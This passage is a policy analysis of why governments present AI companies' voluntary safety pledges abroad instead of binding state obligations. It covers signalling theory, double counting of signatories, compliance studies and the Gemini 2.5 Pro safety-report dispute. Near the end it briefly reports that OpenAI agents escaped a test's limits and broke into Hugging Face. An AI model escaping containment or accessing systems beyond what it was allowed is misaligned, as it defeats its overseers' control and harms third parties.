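American, British, Korean and Indian officials, and a think tank under a Chinese ministry, have presented company promises to other governments instead of saying what their own states would require of AI developers. They have seldom explained why. Officials' statements show an interest in four advantages of company pledges: speed, the first chance to set wording that others adopt, a result for a summit host to announce, and a place in international meetings. Analysts can only infer an interest in three others: freedom to change domestic law, less blame when a promise fails, and protection of home companies from stricter foreign rules. Even the documented interests do not establish a motive, because officials who welcome an advantage have not said it was the reason for their choice.

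### Why governments avoid treaties

Much of the explanation comes from political scientists who asked, long before the AI summits, why governments so often make promises to one another without concluding a treaty. *Why are some international agreements informal?* (Lipson, 1991) gives four reasons. An informal agreement lets a government avoid making a formal and visible national pledge. It also avoids ratification, which in many countries requires the legislature's consent. Governments can reach it quickly and quietly, and they can later change or abandon it. A treaty makes a promise more believable by staking the country's reputation on it, while an informal agreement has a more ambiguous status, which Lipson thinks is exactly why governments find it useful. Governments can use informal agreements even for serious matters, as Washington and Moscow did to settle the Cuban missile crisis.

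One of Lipson's examples is SALT II, a nuclear weapons treaty that the United States negotiated with the Soviet Union but never ratified. In March 1981 the new administration's State Department announced that the United States "would not undercut" the treaty if the Soviets reciprocated. President Reagan did not say so himself until May 1982. He kept criticising the treaty and left unclear which parts his government would observe. In 1984 he reported to Congress that the Soviet Union had violated "political commitments" on arms control, a phrase that covered SALT II. The United States thus got some restraint from its rival without a Senate vote, kept the option of leaving, and could still accuse the Soviets of cheating. The Soviet Union rejected the accusations and made its own.

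Scholars of international law call an agreement "hard" when it is legally binding, is precisely worded, and gives a court or other third party the power to interpret and apply it. Weakening any of these makes the agreement softer. Soft agreements are easier to reach and intrude less on sovereignty. They also let governments learn how a rule works before it binds them, which matters when the subject is poorly understood.

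Company pledges go beyond Lipson's theory because the state is not a party to the promise. Most of his reasons still apply, but quietness does not, since ministers announced the pledges from summit stages and in press releases.

### Gains that officials have claimed

The best-documented gain is speed. A chief executive can sign a pledge without the legislative vote that a statute requires. In September 2023 the White House called the companies' promises "one immediate step and an important bridge to government action". It said it was working with the companies on what they could do at once while it moved on regulation and prepared an executive order. The State Department applied the same reasoning to diplomacy in its 2024 digital strategy. In the chapter *U.S. Leads Global Efforts in AI Governance and Trust*, the department wrote that governments would not have "the luxury of time" with AI,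 and complained that narrow interests had often slowed agreement on other digital questions.

There is a strong innocent explanation for governments offering company pledges. In 2023 the developers had the models, the test results and most of the people who understood them. Only they could start testing the next model differently within weeks, and officials drafting a law would have had to ask them what to put in it. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took roughly this view in the center's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). He called the pledges a valuable first step, provided that binding regulation followed.

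However, Biden signed his executive order a little over three months after the July announcement, and like the company pledges, it needed no vote in Congress. A president can therefore act almost as fast in the state's own name, at least within his existing powers. The companies' knowledge and control explain why they had to promise something, but not why a government would offer other states so little of its own alongside.

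A government that brings a finished text to a negotiation also has a head start on the wording. Delegates with a draft in front of them tend to amend it rather than begin again, and clauses that nobody objects to survive. Blinken and Raimondo announced this aim when they wrote of internationalising the White House commitments, and whole clauses reappeared in the Hiroshima Code. American officials had wanted a leading role for some time. Raimondo told a technology conference in Washington in 2021, "We can't let China write the rules," Fromer and Xu Klein reported in the South China Morning Post article *US and allies must set 'democratic' rules for artificial intelligence*. Blinken said the United States was determined to "shape the terms of our technological future", according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster.

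The two secretaries also gave a less competitive reason. They wrote that the United States was home to many of the leading companies and so had both the ability and the responsibility to lead. A government can sincerely believe this and still welcome the advantage of having written the first draft. No official has said that the administration preferred company pledges to a draft law because pledges would be easier for other countries to adopt. They probably are easier to adopt, since a foreign government can borrow the wording without appearing to import American law.

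Raimondo used the commitments more directly at Bletchley Park. In her speech, published by the U.S. Department of Commerce, she said that the Biden administration's approach to AI risk was "reflected in the voluntary commitments secured by the White House". She was describing U.S. policy through what companies had promised, so the pledge gave her something concrete to report even if no other government had taken up the wording.

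Summit hosts have a more pressing need for something to report, because they have invited the world's press for a fixed date. Dozens of governments must agree on a declaration, and any of them can delay it or refuse to sign, whereas a host can publish a company text with only the companies that are willing. India is the clearest example. Its technology minister called the company commitments a significant outcome of the New Delhi summit, and Nolan counted them among its tangible outputs. They were also ready two days before the governments' declaration. India is on record as wanting a result and regarding the commitments as one, but the claim that it asked companies for promises because governments would promise less is an inference.

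It is reasonable for a host government to want a result from a summit. Deadlines are useful, and an executive who might have put off a decision for months may well sign when a prime minister is waiting. India also had news besides the company pledges. During the same summit it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains, which was a step by the Indian state itself. Publicity for company pledges also exposes the host to criticism of them. The Washington Times (2024) reported from Seoul that "world leaders and top corporate executives" had agreed to new protocols, and in the same sentence that critics thought the voluntary commitments fell far short of what was needed.

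The evidence on gaining a place in meetings comes from China and is more mixed. Governments often arrange cooperation between counterparts, so a country without a safety institute has nobody to send to a meeting of institutes. DigiChina concluded that the lack of an institute had at least partly kept China from formally joining technical discussions on AI safety. China's cabinet, the State Council, had announced in its 2017 AI plan that the country would "actively participate in global governance of AI". Singer and colleagues attribute the government's backing of CnAISDA mainly to this wish to participate. They find it telling that China was prepared to discuss frontier AI outside the United Nations, where it usually prefers to negotiate.

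The company pledge probably did little to win China a place in international AI discussions. Chinese delegates attended the Bletchley and Seoul summits before any company had signed the AIIA Commitments, and in Paris the pledge was only one of three examples in a speech. CnAISDA gave foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart to talk to, and its members could mention the pledge. An obvious explanation for China's inclusion is that a country with some of the world's strongest AI developers belongs in these discussions, whatever it brings. DigiChina also reports speculation that Chinese officials delayed announcing an institute because they feared that nobody would then invite it.

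### Gains that analysts infer

A state that accepts an international obligation limits what its legislature can do later. If a country has promised other states that it will keep a testing law, and its parliament repeals that law, the country is in breach. A pledge by companies does not limit the legislature in this way. Singer and colleagues come closest to documenting this gain when they write that CnAISDA lets China take part in global discussions without imposing binding safety requirements that could make its developers less competitive. In their view, CnAISDA's loose structure also gives the Communist Party more flexibility. This is their interpretation, and no Chinese official has confirmed it.

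Beijing already regulates AI at home, often strictly, so reluctance to regulate cannot fully explain why it offers company pledges. Such pledges also leave a government free to change its rules without answering to other countries. Every government values that freedom, and with AI it has a good excuse for keeping it, because a safety test that makes sense for today's models may be useless for models two years from now. A government that is unsure what to require has reason to wait before making commitments to other countries.

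This freedom lasts only as long as other states don't attach penalties to the pledges. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* points to the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to develop standards against money laundering. Countries that ignored its standards were blacklisted in the financial markets, so in practice the standards were not voluntary. If the G7 attached a similar penalty to an AI code, a government that had welcomed the code as harmless could have much less room to change its mind.

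Avoiding blame is a harder gain to document, since few politicians would admit to arranging for someone else to take it. When a company breaks a promise, journalists write about the company, and the government that announced the promise can join in the criticism. The best evidence comes from Britain. When developers were slow to give its institute the promised access to unreleased models, the failure was theirs, and in May 2024 Britain was announcing new promises from some of the same companies. If the British state had been obliged to test every model before release, the missing access would have been its own breach.

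A government can have a legitimate reason to prefer pledges with milder consequences for a breach. Penalties between states usually hurt both sides, because a country that suspends cooperation to punish a breach also loses the benefits of that cooperation. If breaches are likely even when everyone acts in good faith, both governments may be better off with a promise that neither has to punish. It is also fair to hold a company responsible for its own pledge.

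Company pledges only partly protect a government from blame. A minister who has boasted of securing a promise looks foolish when the company breaks it. Readers may also lose track of who promised what, as The Statesman's mistake about New Delhi suggests. Reagan's complaints about SALT II show that a government can be accused of bad faith over an informal promise almost as easily as over a formal one.

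The last possible gain is protection for home companies. It has the least evidence behind it, though critics may be most tempted to assume it. If foreign governments accept a voluntary code modelled on what a country's companies already do, they may see less need for a strict law of their own. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, treat soft law as a possible alternative, complement or antagonist to hard law. A voluntary code that displaced a strict law would be an antagonist.

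American and Korean officials have both connected AI governance with their companies' interests, but their arguments are about opening markets rather than escaping regulation. In remarks published by the U.S. Department of State, an American official called making AI more inclusive a matter of national interest and of "the interests of our firms, of our entrepreneurs, of our investors". The official then named governance as the foundation for this and cited the companies' voluntary commitments as an example of progress. South Korea's prime minister made a similar argument at the Seoul forum, where Korean companies gained useful publicity by signing the Business Pledge beside much larger American ones.

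No direct evidence from any of the five countries shows that a government offered company pledges to hold off a foreign law. An innocent explanation for offering them is that companies selling in many countries, and their customers, would like one set of expectations. Even if some US officials hoped a voluntary code would make a binding law unnecessary, the European Union, which helped negotiate the Hiroshima Code, went on to adopt its binding AI Act.

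### What a company's signature reveals about the state

Governments that make promises want other governments to believe them. Words alone do little to persuade, because a government that planned to break its promise would say the same thing. A signal is informative if a government that didn't intend to keep its promise would lose too much by sending it.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, describes two kinds of costly signal. A leader can sink costs by committing resources at the start, for instance by mobilising troops, or tie hands by making a public commitment that people at home will punish the leader for breaking. With tied hands, the leader faces a penalty only for backing down. In Fearon's game-theoretic model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. He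 acknowledges that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not apply in every real case. Historians of crises since 1945 have found few in which fear of a domestic audience mattered much.

By either measure, a government gives up very little when it presents a company pledge. The company pays for the tests, and its reputation suffers if it skips them. A government could have announced the same thirteen companies' pledges in New Delhi whether it planned strict rules or none. Other states therefore learned something about the companies' intentions but very little about India's.

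CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in a policy brief. It counts public commitments to test AI models as a way of tying hands, and one of its case studies covers companies' signals about large language models. But a commitment ties only the hands of whoever makes it. CSET warns that private companies lead much of the innovation in AI and that their incentives may differ from those of their home state. A developer could be serious about testing when its home government had lost interest, or the other way round.

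Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty they identify, type shift, is that a state's intentions can change because new people take office or the same people change their minds. Another, power shift, is that a penalty that deters a state today may look trivial once AI has made that state far stronger. They also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to gain from it.

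Their scenario is extreme, but type shift, a change in what a government wants, is common at summits. The administration that presented the White House commitments abroad left office in January 2025. The companies' promises did not lapse then, but they were no longer evidence of what the American government wanted.

A company pledge is better evidence of a state's intentions when the state also spends money or takes a risk. Britain funded a testing institute, and that money would be wasted if the government did not care about tests. CSET lists investment in testing facilities among its examples of sunk costs. The Biden administration committed itself a little by telling Americans that an executive order would follow the pledges, and it issued the order within weeks of the September announcement. CSET adds that officials and executives are more credible when their messages are compatible.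 In these cases, other governments can learn from what the state spent or risked, and the companies' signatures add only some detail.

China's case is different because the ministry has links to the text and an earlier industry pledge fed into regulation. A foreign government could reasonably read the AIIA Commitments as a hint about future Chinese rules, but not as a promise. Chinese leaders may still be able to make binding promises without competitive elections. *Autocratic Audience Costs* argues that domestic groups in non-democracies can hold leaders to account if they can coordinate and if they think badly of backing down. But a leader would first have to stake his own standing on the promise, and in Paris and Shanghai it was CAICT officials who spoke about the companies' pledge.

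Foreign observers may still treat companies as part of the state, whether or not they should. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers discussed AlphaGo, a superhuman program that plays the board game Go, built by DeepMind, a company in the same corporate group as Google. The researchers consistently connected the company's abilities with American state power. Observers who think like this will take an American company's promise as an American promise and will blame Washington if the company breaks it, even if the government had hoped to keep its distance from the pledge.

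### An invented example

The following numbers are made up, and only their relative size matters. Suppose a government can either present a company's pledge at a summit or accept an obligation in its own name. It values diplomatic credit, wants to avoid political damage at home, and expects some blame if the promise fails.

| | Company pledge | State obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic credit | 6 | 10 |
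| Cost at home | 1 | 7 |
| Chance of breach | 50% | 20% |
| Blame if there is a breach | 2 | 8 |
| Expected blame | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 |
| Net gain | 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 | 10 − 7 − 1.6 = 1.4 |

The government chooses the pledge because an obligation would do it more political harm at home. The obligation is much likelier to be kept and earns 4 more in credit, but that harm is greater by 6, and the difference in expected blame is only 0.6.

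The chance of breach hardly affects the choice. If the government knew that the companies would break their pledge, it would still net 3 from presenting it, more than twice what the obligation is worth. If the government knew that it would keep the obligation, the obligation would also net 3, but the pledge would still be worth more at its original odds of breach. A government with these payoffs therefore has little reason to find out whether the companies are likely to keep their word.

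Other states can make the obligation the better choice by giving the pledge less credit. The pledge costs the government 2 in total, so its credit must exceed 3.4 to beat the obligation's net gain of 1.4. Other states could also give the obligation more credit, but it would need more than 12.6. The obligation also becomes the better choice if its cost to the government falls below 4.4. That could happen if the legislature had already passed a testing law, so that the government would only be promising other countries to keep it.

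The table does not measure whether anyone tests a model properly, so the government's net gain would be the same if the tests were useless. It also treats the two options as mutually exclusive, but a government can present a pledge in July and prepare a law for the following year, as the Biden administration said it was doing with its "bridge". The figure for blame assumes that somebody notices the breach. A breach could easily go unnoticed under a text like the Seoul Commitments, which leaves the judgement to the companies.

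This comparison also leaves out timing. A government gets credit on the day it announces a pledge, but any blame may come years later, when another minister holds the post. This makes the pledge even more attractive to the person choosing. However, governments meet repeatedly. If other states halved the credit for a pledge after seeing one broken, the next pledge would earn 3 instead of 6, and the government would do better to offer an obligation.

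The credit can also shrink even if companies keep their pledges, because it depends on what other governments care about that year. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* reports that at a later G7 summit, leaders hardly discussed governing the most advanced systems, although the G7 had produced the Hiroshima Code. Attention had moved to innovation, sovereignty and competition. A government that brought safety pledges to such a meeting could expect less than 6 in credit for them.

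## What other states receive

A government that presents a company pledge gets credit immediately, but other governments benefit only if the company then changes its behavior. They therefore have reason to care whom they can question if the company doesn't. Climate diplomats have worked on this problem for longer, because countries, cities and companies all make promises about the same emissions.

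### Four tests from climate policy

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each member state must submit a nationally determined contribution, a plan for limiting its greenhouse gas emissions. The state chooses its own target and has no legal duty to reach it. But it must pursue domestic measures aimed at the target, submit a new plan every five years, publish an inventory of its emissions and report on its progress. Independent experts review the reports. If a state fails to submit a plan or a report, a committee can raise the matter with it but cannot punish it.

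Companies and cities make climate promises too. Governments welcomed these promises in Paris, and the UN keeps a public register of them, but they are not nationally determined contributions. When President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, a large group of American companies, cities and states declared "We Are Still In". They could cut their own emissions, but they could not submit a national plan for the United States or be accountable to other governments for one.

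Double counting is a familiar problem in carbon accounting. Suppose a steelmaker replaces a furnace and emits 100 tonnes less carbon dioxide. The company and its city each report the reduction, and it also appears in the national inventory. All three reports are true, but anyone who adds them up gets 300 tonnes. If the country sells the reduction to another country, the Paris accounting rules require the seller to add 100 tonnes back to its own total, so that only the buyer can count the reduction towards its target.

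These rules suggest four tests for a company pledge that a government presents as a national contribution:

- The company does something that it would not have done anyway. Climate specialists call this additionality.
- A government answers to other governments for the result.
- Somebody checks what happened, preferably by a known date.
- Nobody counts the same promise twice.

Additionality is the hardest to establish because it depends on what a company would have done without the promise. The concept comes from carbon credit trading, where buyers want to know that their money made a difference. The Paris Agreement does not apply it to national plans, so a country can submit a target it would have reached anyway. A company pledge that fails this test therefore has a precedent in national climate targets, but it gives other states nothing they would not otherwise have had.

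### Where the comparison fails

Governments can add up their climate plans and compare the total with the cuts needed, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. AI safety has no such common unit. Nobody can add up red-teaming exercises and watermarks, or work out how much risk the Seoul Commitments removed. Double counting can therefore only mean counting the same company or the same promise twice, and a company that appears on two lists may have made a different promise each time. Anthropic, for example, promised in 2024 to set risk thresholds and in 2026 to publish statistics on how people use its models.

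A large cut in one country's emissions can also offset a small increase in another's, but AI risks may not add up this way. If nineteen developers hold back a model that could help someone make a biological weapon and a twentieth releases one, the nineteen have not prevented the harm. A long list of signatories therefore protects less against this kind of risk than it appears to, and the company missing from the list may matter most.

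Finally, a country can count the emissions its own factories produce, but it is harder to decide which nation has contributed when a company tests an AI model. A model tested in California may be in use in Nairobi the next day, and users there benefit from the test whichever government asked for it. This is a point in favour of company pledges, because the benefit can cross borders without government help.

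### Ninety signatures from 54 companies

Most of the names on the pledges are public, so it is easy to check for repeats. The table below covers five of the texts that governments or state bodies have presented abroad, plus the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 (the 2026 Accord). NDTV Profit named the six companies that signed the accord with President Trump. The counts include companies that joined later, such as Apple. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Apple made the White House commitments in July 2024.

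| Company | White House commitments | Seoul Commitments | Seoul AI Business Pledge | AIIA Commitments | New Delhi commitments | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Google | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| OpenAI | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Cohere | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Microsoft | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Meta | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Amazon | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | |
| IBM | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
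| Nvidia | ✓ | ✓ | | | | ✓ |
| Inflection AI | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| Adobe | ✓ | | ✓ | | | |
| Salesforce | ✓ | | ✓ | | | |
| Naver | | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Samsung | | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| xAI | | ✓ | | | | ✓ |
| Zhipu | | ✓ | | ✓ | | |
| MiniMax | | ✓ | | ✓ | | |
| 01.AI | | ✓ | | ✓ | | |
| Companies that signed no other text | 4 | 4 | 5 | 19 | 4 | 0 |
| Total signatures | 16 | 20 | 15 | 22 | 11 | 6 |

The six lists contain 90 signatures from 54 companies. Eighteen companies supplied three fifths of the signatures, and the other 36 signed one text each. The New Delhi column includes only the eleven of thirteen companies that The Asia Group named, so the true number of companies could be 55 or 56. Counting Ant and its affiliate Alibaba as one company would lower the total by one.

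In order of first publication, the White House text began with 16 companies (including Apple), then the Seoul Commitments added 10 new ones, the Business Pledge 5, the Chinese pledge 19, New Delhi 4 and the 2026 Accord none. The Chinese pledge thus added as many new companies as the American, Korean, British and Indian efforts that followed the White House text combined. The Chinese list also overlaps with the others, which is why Singer counted only 16 new companies among its first 17 signatories in January 2025.

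Some of the overlap is double counting. At Seoul, half of the twenty signatories were repeating the eight White House commitments. The Biden administration had already presented these as America's contribution, and Britain and South Korea then presented them as a result of their summit, but other states received them only once. The Seoul promises on thresholds were new, as were the New Delhi promises on usage statistics and languages, and a fair count would include them separately.

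State documents and company promises can also be counted together. *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, described China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 "alongside voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies". Readers could easily take both as China's actions on AI safety, although only the companies could carry out the commitments.

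### What companies did after signing

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to find out whether companies kept the White House commitments. The commitments do not specify what counts as keeping them, so the researchers broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase in the text. For example, they drew four questions from the promise on societal risks, including whether the company empowers its trust and safety team. To earn a point on that question, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

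The researchers scored 16 companies on the 30 questions, giving 480 scores, and used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363. The whole group settled the rest.

On average, companies met 16 of the 30 criteria, or 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 25, followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Apple, which had signed less than six months before the cut-off, met four. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent.

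The companies did worst on protecting unreleased model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this promise, and the best three met two of its three criteria. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 per cent in their abstract and 22.9 per cent in their results. The lower figure must be right, because with eleven zeros and no score above two thirds, the average cannot exceed 21 per cent. The companies did best on watermarking, averaging 92 per cent, partly because those that make no audio or visual models got full marks. The eight that do make them averaged 84 per cent.

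For a foreign government, the most informative score is probably the one for sharing information with governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, both for agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Google's score may be too low, because the company had given earlier Gemini models to Britain's institute, according to Fortune (2025). Still, there is little public evidence that governments other than the American and British ones received much information under this promise.

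It is much less clear that the pledge changed what companies did. All 16 published what their models can do, but Wang and colleagues point out that companies have a commercial reason to do so anyway, since customers want to know. They also suspect that the first seven companies scored well because their business practices fitted the commitments better even before they signed. The study has no scores from before July 2023 for comparison, and the White House never set up a way to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies in future report on each promise, for instance after six months, so that outsiders can see whether they changed anything.

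An earlier check by MIT Technology Review was more favourable on technical work. Wang and colleagues report that the magazine wrote to the first seven signatories a year after they made the pledge and received six replies. It found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of information sharing and public reporting.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

One part of the Seoul Commitments is easier to check, because the companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eleven signatories that had published one and seven that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. METR later counted twelve published policies among the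 twenty signatories.

A company can publish a framework without keeping its promise. The Midas Project, a watchdog that runs its own tracker of the Seoul pledge, examined the frameworks' contents and found that most of the sixteen original signatories had failed to meet every part of the pledge, according to its press release of 19 February 2025 (The Midas Project, 2025). It named Meta and xAI among them, although METR lists both as having published something (in xAI's case a draft). The two trackers don't contradict each other, since METR was indexing documents without endorsing them. A minister could therefore accurately quote METR's figure as a success, even while an opponent quoted The Midas Project's equally accurate finding as a failure.

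All three Chinese signatories were on METR's list of companies without a framework, and AI Frontiers reported later in 2025 that none of them had fulfilled the Seoul Commitments. MiniMax and 01.AI had joined only three days before the Paris summit, so they could hardly have met the deadline, but Zhipu had had almost nine months. The limited progress since has come mainly through disclosure and testing under the Chinese pledge, neither of which replaces the framework with thresholds that Zhipu promised at Seoul. METR's list also includes companies from France, the United Arab Emirates and the United States.

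### What public evidence can show

A company scored zero in Wang and colleagues' study if they found no adequate public document, so a zero does not prove that the company did nothing. Of the eight White House commitments, only the one on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security may have good reason not to describe it. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for low scores on rewards for outsiders who find flaws, because a reward works only if people know about it. The average score for these rewards was 34 per cent, and eight companies scored zero.

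Public documents can also make a company look better than it is. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any real step towards a promise, even if the company also acted against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company can also raise its score by writing a better web page, without changing how it builds or releases a model.

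Other governments can therefore learn from such studies which companies explain what they are doing and which promises companies tend not to address. Finding out whether the model weights are safe would require an inspection, which the pledge did not include. The OECD's reporting under the Hiroshima Code has the same limit.

### The case for pledges

Defenders of company pledges can accept nearly all of this and still argue that a published promise gives everyone a text to point to. Wang and colleagues could score 16 companies on the same questions because the companies had signed the same text. A journalist who asks why a report is late no longer has to argue that companies ought to publish reports. The pledges also gave people in several countries common terms for what they want from developers, such as "red-teaming" and "threshold". These benefits could help other states even if no government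 enforces the pledges.

A 2025 complaint about Google is a good test of this argument. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March that year without a safety report, and said the model beat competitors on industry benchmarks. On 3 April the head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that Google would publish a report when the model went into full production, although Google had already made it free to all its users.

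On 9 April, Fortune assessed Google's delay in publishing safety information about the model against the White House commitments, the Hiroshima Code and the Seoul Commitments. It also asked whether the British or American safety institute had tested the model, and Google did not answer. A week later, 22 days after the release, Google published a short model card, a document that describes a model and its safety tests. On 28 April, Google added more detail and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

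In an open letter on 29 August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its word. The activist group PauseAI published the letter, whose signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne and the Bishop of Oxford. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the agencies and outside groups that test each model. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute).

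It is harder to say whether Google broke the pledge than the letter suggests. PauseAI's background paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, relies on two clauses. The first requires companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google said it had run tests before the release, and PauseAI claimed only that Google had violated the spirit of this clause. The second requires companies to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. PauseAI said Google had explicitly violated this clause, because it had not said whether any government was involved, even when reporters asked.

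The second complaint is stronger. Google promised to explain the part governments play, and declining to answer a direct question about it at least defeats the purpose of that promise. Google could reply that the clause sets no date and does not clearly require a separate explanation with each model. The complaint about lateness has less support in the wording, since none of the three texts sets a deadline for a model's safety report.

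The complaint led Google to tell TIME that it had shared the model with the British institute and with outside firms including Apollo Research, but that the institute had received it only after the release. Without the pledge, the parliamentarians would have had less reason to ask and Google less reason to reply. The answer came five months late, but it was useful to a government that wanted to know whether a public institute had tested the model before people began to use it.

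However, the standard was less clear than defenders of pledges might hope. TIME and Nolan both dated the Seoul summit to February 2024, three months too early. In a House of Lords exchange that Westminster Brief reproduces, a peer said that companies had agreed at Bletchley not to release frontier models without a safety card explaining who had tested them. Companies made no such agreement there, and the minister who replied did not correct the mistake. People who want to complain about a broken promise need to know who made it, when and in what words, and the growing number of similar texts has made this harder to find out.

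Other companies also delayed safety reports or did not publish them. TIME reported that xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, and that OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, the same delay as Google's. According to Nolan, OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. A company can give that reason whenever it has a stronger model on sale. PauseAI's British director said his group had concentrated on Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London.

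### Whether any government acted

British politicians had been asking about Google's compliance before the letter appeared. On 24 June 2025 a member asked whether the technology secretary would discuss it with the company. The junior minister Feryal Clark replied on 2 July that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the AI Security Institute had ongoing discussions with developers (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). Two more questions followed that day. One was about the government's assessment of Google's compliance. Clark gave the same reply five days later and welcomed Google's recently published safety framework (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). The other was about how the government would help ensure that every Seoul signatory kept its promises, and Clark's answer was almost the same (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

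Clark never said whether Google had complied. Officials may have pressed the company harder in private, since the institute depends on Google's goodwill for access and would have had reason to keep a dispute quiet. In October another minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that the institute tests models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration" with developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

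The other two governments with a stake in the promise, South Korea and the United States, do not appear in these exchanges. South Korea co-hosted the summit, and the United States is Google's home country, where a new administration had taken office two months before Gemini 2.5 Pro was released.

In a December 2025 debate, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said she did not completely agree with the government "that AI companies are conforming with international agreements", and she asked for a law making testing compulsory. The ministerial extracts in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025) show that Narayan replied by listing the institute's work and existing laws, but gave no date for a bill and did not answer her point about compliance. If Dodds described the government's position correctly, ministers had formed a favourable view of the companies without publishing the reasons.

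Google's conduct seems to have improved with its next major model, Gemini 3. A member of Parliament wrote in January 2026 that the company had given the institute access to the model before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with theirs. Narayan declined to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The letter may have helped with Gemini 3, but Google had also shared earlier Gemini models with the institute, so it may have just returned to its old practice. If Britain, as host of the summit, won't tell its own parliament which companies give it access, other states are unlikely to learn this from the British government.

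By 2026 MPs were asking about the pledges themselves rather than Google. In May, Iqbal Mohamed asked whether relying on voluntary commitments was insufficient, and Narayan began his answer with the regulations that already apply to AI, as Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026) records. In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the incident on 4 September. She asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether the government still considered the companies' voluntary commitments sufficient, and requested a reply by 18 September.

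## Substitution or first step: pledges and the promises states make themselves

Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient, raising the possibility that pledges substitute for stronger measures. Defenders of pledges think they lead to such measures. Both claims depend on what governments would have done if the companies had promised nothing, so the dates of pledges and laws alone cannot show which is right.

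### The two arguments

The substitution argument has four steps:

1. Something about AI alarms people, and they want their government to act.
2. Presenting a company pledge costs the government less than accepting an obligation.
3. The pledge satisfies enough people that the pressure on the government falls.
4. The government therefore stops short of an obligation that it would otherwise have accepted.

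The argument depends largely on whether the pledge reduces pressure for a law. If people are still demanding one a month after the companies have signed, the pledge has given the government very little extra time. The argument also fails if the government would have refused an obligation anyway, because then the pledge has replaced nothing.

The first-step argument starts from ignorance rather than pressure:

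1. Officials do not yet know what to require of AI developers, and the companies know more than they do.
2. Writing and keeping a pledge settles what terms like "red-teaming" mean and shows which practices work.
3. Legislators can copy the wording, and companies that already follow it have less reason to resist.
4. Law therefore comes sooner, or works better, than it would have without the pledge.

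Companies that make pledges may not support laws that enforce them. For example, a company that happily promises to hire an auditor may still fight a law that allows fines based on the auditor's findings. Legislators who base a law on a pledge may also reproduce its gaps.

Suppose a country announces a pledge in July and passes a testing law the following spring. This fits the argument that pledges are a first step toward law, but a frightening new model could have caused both. The evidence would be stronger if the law reused unusual wording from the pledge, or if companies that already ran the tests had dropped their opposition to the bill. If pledges were instead a substitute for law, ministers would cite the pledge as a reason to delay a bill, public demand for one would fade, and similar countries without a pledge would legislate sooner.

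A pledge can also lead to domestic law without leading to any promise between states. China has gone from an industry pledge to binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, but it has no obligation to other countries to keep those rules. In such a case, the pledge was a first step toward domestic law but may still have been a substitute for an international commitment.

### From the White House commitments to an executive order

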